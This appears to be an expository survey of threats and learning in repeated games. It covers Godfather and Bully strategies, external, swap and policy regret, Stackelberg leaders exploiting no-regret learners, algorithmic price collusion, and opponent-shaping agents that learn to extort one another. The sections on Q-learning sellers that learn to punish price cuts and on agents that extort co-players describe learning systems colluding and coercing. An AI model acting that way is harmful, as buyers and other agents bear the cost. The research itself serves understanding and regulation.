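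Always cooperating is the learner's best reply to Godfather. A learner that does so gets 3 a round, while one that always defects gets 3.5 once and 1 from then on, and one that alternates averages 2.5. Punishing a learner that keeps defecting also hurts Godfather, which gets 1 a round but would get 1.5 by giving way.

The learners in the experiment used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action and updates the estimates after every round. They chose at random in a tenth of rounds and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. Some learners had no memory of earlier rounds, while others remembered their own last action. The table gives the leader's average payoff over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds. It includes results for the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1.

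| Game | Learner | Bully's payoff | Godfather's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | No memory | 3.38 | 2.85 |
| Chicken | Remembers its last action | 3.37 | 2.95 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No memory | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Remembers its last action | 1.20 | 2.95 |

Bully does well in chicken but fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where the learner's best reply to any fixed action is to defect. Godfather plays tit-for-tat there and trains the learner to cooperate, but this works reliably only if the learner has a memory, because the punishment comes one round after the defection. A learner that has gone back to cooperating by then gets 0, and without a memory it attributes that payoff to cooperating rather than to its earlier defection.

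Leaders can also harm each other. Two Bullies playing chicken would both defect forever and get 1 each, whereas two Godfathers would cooperate. Littman and Stone note that an agent may also benefit if it convinces a leader that it can't recognize the effects of its own actions, because it is then not worth threatening.

Godfather punishes as severely as it can, however much this lowers its own payoff. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) instead looks for the punishment that leaves the punisher best off among those severe enough to deter. This applies the mildest-threat principle to self-driving cars that other drivers might otherwise bully.

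### Three kinds of regret

Many learning methods aim to keep regret low, where regret is the amount by which the learner could have done better in hindsight. The answer depends on what the learner imagines changing:

```
external regret  =  max over a of  Σ [ u(a, b_t)      - u(a_t, b_t) ]
swap regret      =  max over f of  Σ [ u(f(a_t), b_t) - u(a_t, b_t) ]
policy regret    =  max over a of  Σ [ u(a, b_t(a))   - u(a_t, b_t) ]

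u       = learner's payoff
a_t     = learner's action in round t
b_t     = other side's action in round t
a       = a single action used in every round
f       = a rule that replaces each action with some action
b_t(a)  = what the other side would have done in round t
          if the learner had always played a
```

External regret compares the learner's results with those it would have had from always using the best single action. Swap regret makes this comparison separately for each action the learner used, counting only the rounds in which it used that action. Both measures hold the other side's actions fixed, while policy regret accounts for how the other side would have responded if the learner had acted differently. A learner is "no-regret" if its average external regret per round shrinks towards zero.

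The difference matters when punishment is delayed. Take the version of the standard example in which the two sides act at the same moment, and a target that pays and suffers the harm gets -140. Suppose the threatener does the harm in every round that follows a refusal. Ignoring the first round, the results per round are:

| Target's behaviour | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
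| Always pays | -40 | 40 | 0 |
| Always refuses | -100 | 0 | 60 |

A target that always pays is never harmed, so by the standard of external regret it could have kept its 40 each round. A target that always refuses is harmed every round, and by the same standard paying would only have added to its losses. A learner that minimizes external regret will therefore end up refusing, and will never learn that its refusals trigger the harm. Under policy regret, which accounts for how the threatener would have responded, it would compare its -100 with the -40 it would have got by always paying.

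*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two standards can conflict in this way, so that any play that does well by one does badly by the other. It also shows that the conflict disappears if the other side uses a suitable no-regret algorithm. A threatener with a fixed rule for punishing refusals isn't using such an algorithm, so that second result doesn't apply.

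The learner doesn't connect refusal with punishment because the punishment is delayed. In the original example, the threatener carries out the threat in the same round as the refusal, so refusing a committed threat always gives -100 and complying always gives -40. A learner that minimizes external regret will then learn to comply.

Low policy regret doesn't always benefit a target. The policy-regret learner pays 40 in every round, while a threatener who understood the external-regret learner would leave it alone, since punishing it costs the threatener 10 and doesn't change the learner's behavior. Policy regret treats the threatener's rule as fixed, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the threatener adopted the rule because the target would give in.

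The simple form of policy regret is also limited because it compares the learner only with constant actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) points out this limit in earlier work on repeated games. Suppose the threatener carried out the threat only after two refusals in a row. Paying 40 every second round would cost the target an average of 20 a round, but a target that paid 40 every round would have no policy regret, because the only alternative considered is refusing every time. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a broader definition, which also compares the learner with policies that depend on what has happened so far.

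### What a leader can gain from a learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a leader can get an average payoff arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, an opponent that minimizes external regret. The Stackelberg value is the most a leader could get in a single round by visibly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, to which the opponent responds optimally.

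The standard example shows why. Suppose the threatener makes a binding threat in each of 10,000 rounds. Each refusal leaves the target 60 worse off than compliance would have, and so adds 60 to its regret. If its total regret stays below 6,000, it refuses fewer than 100 times. The threatener then averages at least 39.5 a round, close to the 40 it would get if the target always complied.

*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a leader needs exponentially many rounds to approach its Stackelberg value against some no-regret learners.

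Deng and colleagues also identify three cases in which the leader can't get more than the Stackelberg value: when the leader's and learner's payoffs always add up to the same amount, when the learner has only two possible actions, such as complying and refusing, and when the learner has low swap regret. Outside these cases, leaders can sometimes do better against "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far would have been clearly lower than another's. Several common learning algorithms are mean-based.

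The following invented game shows how. The leader can be gentle or harsh, and the learner can trade, give in or fight.

| | Learner trades | Learner gives in | Learner fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader is gentle** | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, -1) |
| **Leader is harsh** | (0, -9) | (2, 0) | (-1, 1) |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 1. The leader can get this by always being gentle, in which case the learner trades, or by being harsh half the time, in which case the learner is willing to give in. Being harsh more often would make the learner fight.

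Now suppose the learner always picks the action with the best total so far, and trades if there is a tie. The leader is gentle for 100 rounds and then harsh for the next 100.

1. In the gentle phase the learner trades. By the end, trading has a total of 100, giving in has 0 and fighting has -100.
2. In the harsh phase the total for trading falls by 9 a round, so after 12 rounds the learner stops trading.
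3. Fighting would now be the best reply, but its total is still negative because of the gentle phase. The learner gives in for the remaining 88 rounds.

The leader collects 276 over 200 rounds, or 1.38 a round. The learner ends with -8, and no single action played in every round would have given it more than 0, so its external regret is only 8. Its swap regret is 96, mostly because it would have gained 88 by fighting whenever it gave in. A learner that kept its swap regret low would have started fighting much sooner.

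*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which a leader can get well above its Stackelberg value. But low swap regret doesn't protect a target against ordinary threats, because the threatener's Stackelberg value already includes the 40 it extracts in the standard example.

All these results treat the learner's algorithm as given. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which both sides choose their algorithms strategically, and one side knows the payoffs exactly while the other has only partial information about them. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed side gets its Stackelberg value. In some games, however, the less informed side can't get its own Stackelberg value in any equilibrium, however long they play. A threatener that doesn't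 know how much its target stands to lose therefore can't count on finding out through repeated demands. A target that looks ahead may choose replies that don't reveal it.

### Committing to a rule for many rounds

A leader can gain more by committing to a rule for a whole series of rounds. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) studies a follower that sees the leader's rule at the start and works out the best reply. Selten's backward induction doesn't undo the threat, because the leader has bound itself to punish even when punishing no longer benefits it.

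One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader plans to defect for part of the game and cooperate for the rest. If the follower ever defects, the leader defects in all remaining rounds. The table shows this rule applied to a game of 100 rounds.

| Leader defects in the first | Leader's average | Follower's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 2.97 | 3.02 |
| 50 rounds | 3.97 | 1.52 |
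| 67 rounds | 4.31 | 1.01 |
| 68 rounds | 1 | 1 |

In the first three cases, the follower cooperates until the last round and then defects, when the leader can no longer punish it. With 68 bad rounds, the follower would do better to defect from the start, so the leader's plan fails. The bad rounds must also come first, because the follower accepts them only to reach the good ones.

The follower in this game always gets at least 1, the same as in a single round, because defecting guarantees that much. Collina and colleagues note that in other games repetition can leave the follower arbitrarily worse off. The simultaneous version of the standard example is such a game. In a single round, the target never pays, since paying can't prevent harm that the threatener inflicts at the same time. The threatener then does best by doing no harm, and both get 0. Over 20 rounds, the threatener can commit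 to doing the harm after every refusal. The target pays in the first 19 rounds and refuses in the last, so it loses an average of 38 a round. Raising the demand and the harm together would increase this loss without limit.

A threat of this kind must also be simple enough for the target to understand. Collina and colleagues prove that finding the best reply to a leader's rule can be computationally intractable, even if the rule is quick to run. The rules they recommend avoid this problem by specifying what the follower should do in each round.

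### Prices that algorithms learn

Sellers that use learning algorithms to set prices could learn to punish each other for price cuts. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market, and the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish price cuts, which nobody had programmed them to do. If one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. Timo Klein (2021) found similar behaviour when sellers took turns setting prices.

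Many economists regard this pattern of reward and punishment as essential to collusion. They think that if prices are high without it, some seller has failed to maximize its profit. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. They study a market in which one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm and a second then chooses its prices to maximize its own revenue. Prices end up high even if the second seller ignores everything the first does and so can't threaten it.

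For example, suppose buyers will pay up to 100, production costs nothing, and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The second seller charges 40 in half the rounds and 100 in the others, at random. The first seller would average 39 a round by charging 39 and winning every round, but 49.5 by charging 99 and winning half of them, so it learns to charge 99. The second seller then earns 20 a round, and buyers pay 69.5 on average. If the second seller always charged 98 to try to win every round, the first would learn to charge 97, and the second would earn nothing.

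Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers earn at least a fixed fraction of what a monopolist would, provided the second seller earns as much as it would by choosing prices at random. The fractions in their proofs are small, but numerical results suggest prices reach at least about 74% of the monopoly level. They also find an equilibrium without threats, in which the first seller uses an algorithm with low swap regret and neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

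The result depends on one seller committing first and the other adapting to that commitment. If both use algorithms with low swap regret, prices fall to the competitive level. In the simplest version of the market, the same happens if both use mean-based no-regret algorithms.

Researchers have proposed other explanations for high prices. Ibrahim Abada and colleagues (2024) found that algorithms can reach high prices by exploring too little, even if they have too little memory to punish anyone. Karsten Hansen and colleagues (2021) showed that two identical algorithms may always try the same prices at the same time, and so never learn that undercutting is profitable. Both explanations involve a failure to maximize profit, so they fit the traditional view better than Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result does.

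The disagreement affects what regulators should look for. A ban on algorithms that punish price cuts would address the behaviour Calvano and colleagues found, but not a seller that charges random prices. Some economists have suggested checking sellers for high swap regret instead. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' work implies regulators would have to check every seller, because one that passes can still end up charging high prices if its competitor fails. Their work also implies that high prices alone aren't evidence of a threat.

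### Shaping another agent's learning

Bully and Godfather are fixed strategies written by people. In opponent shaping, an agent learns for itself how to influence what another agent learns. An ordinary learner tries to improve its payoff against the other's current strategy, whereas a shaping agent considers the strategy the other will have after its next update:

```
ordinary learner:  choose x to maximize  V(x, y)
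shaping agent:     choose x to maximize  V(x, y + Δy(x))

V      = the agent's long-run payoff
x, y   = its own strategy and the other agent's
Δy(x)  = the change that the other agent will make after facing x
```

To shape how another agent learns, an agent can directly calculate Δy, the other agent's learning update, but it then has to assume how the other agent learns. That assumption may be wrong, especially if the other agent is also trying to shape its opponent. Alternatively, a slow learner can play through many updates of a faster one and discover what influences it, but designers then have to decide in advance which agent is slow and which is fast.

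Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, avoid both requirements. They use neural networks that can adapt to the history of play within a single game, as language models adapt to their prompt. The networks play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets -1.

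In half of their training games, the agents faced another learning agent. In the rest, they faced a simple opponent that had a fixed probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. These probabilities were drawn at random. Nobody told an agent which kind of opponent it had, so it had to work this out as it played. The agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers then repeated the training with parts of the set-up removed.

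| Training | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed pool, opponents not identified | Cooperation |
| Mixed pool, opponents identified at the start | Defection |
| Only other learning agents as opponents | Defection |

Both changes remove the need to infer what the opponent is like. Weis and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting within the game is what makes cooperation possible. They tested this explanation in three steps:

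1. They trained an agent only against the simple opponents. It learned to identify the opponent and settle on a good reply within one game.
2. They froze this agent, so that it could still adapt during a game but no longer changed between games, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, inducing it to cooperate while taking a larger share of the payoffs.
3. They let two such extortioners play and learn against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within games and over the course of training.

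Two extortion strategies that never change, each demanding a fixed multiple of the other's gain, end in mutual defection. The third step is consistent with this result because it involves agents that adapt. An agent that can adapt has a reason to cooperate more with an extortioner, because doing so raises its own payoff. When both agents extort and both adapt, each gives the other this reason.

### How far the result reaches

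The ablations support the explanation well within this experiment, particularly since two different learning methods produced the main result. One was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other used a network that predicted how the game would continue, and chose actions by simulating the next 15 rounds. For this second method, removing the simple opponents also changed the network's initial training data, so that comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed pool. The same comparison with the standard algorithm doesn't have this problem.

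The third step was less reliable. With the standard algorithm, the two extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

They also suggest that their method could scale to large AI models, which already adapt to what they see and train on varied data, but this remains a conjecture. The experiment used small networks, two players and a single game with two actions, so it doesn't show whether large models would extort each other in more complex settings, or whether they would still end up cooperating.

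The evidence that one agent can teach another to cooperate is somewhat broader. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, trained an agent that learns a cooperative and a hostile strategy and switches between them according to how the other player behaves. It works much like Godfather, but learns how to reward and punish instead of following a fixed rule. It led standard learning agents to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected, and the researchers tested the method in four kinds of game. The agent estimates what is good for the other player from what would be good for itself in the same position, so the method requires both players to have the same actions and similar incentives.

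A threatener and its target have different actions and opposed interests. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that shape each other can reach mutual cooperation, which is better for both than mutual defection. The standard example of a threat has no such outcome, because any payment to the threatener comes from the target. If each agent tries to train the other, the slower learner has the advantage, as it did among imitators. The threatener may carry out many threats before either gives way.
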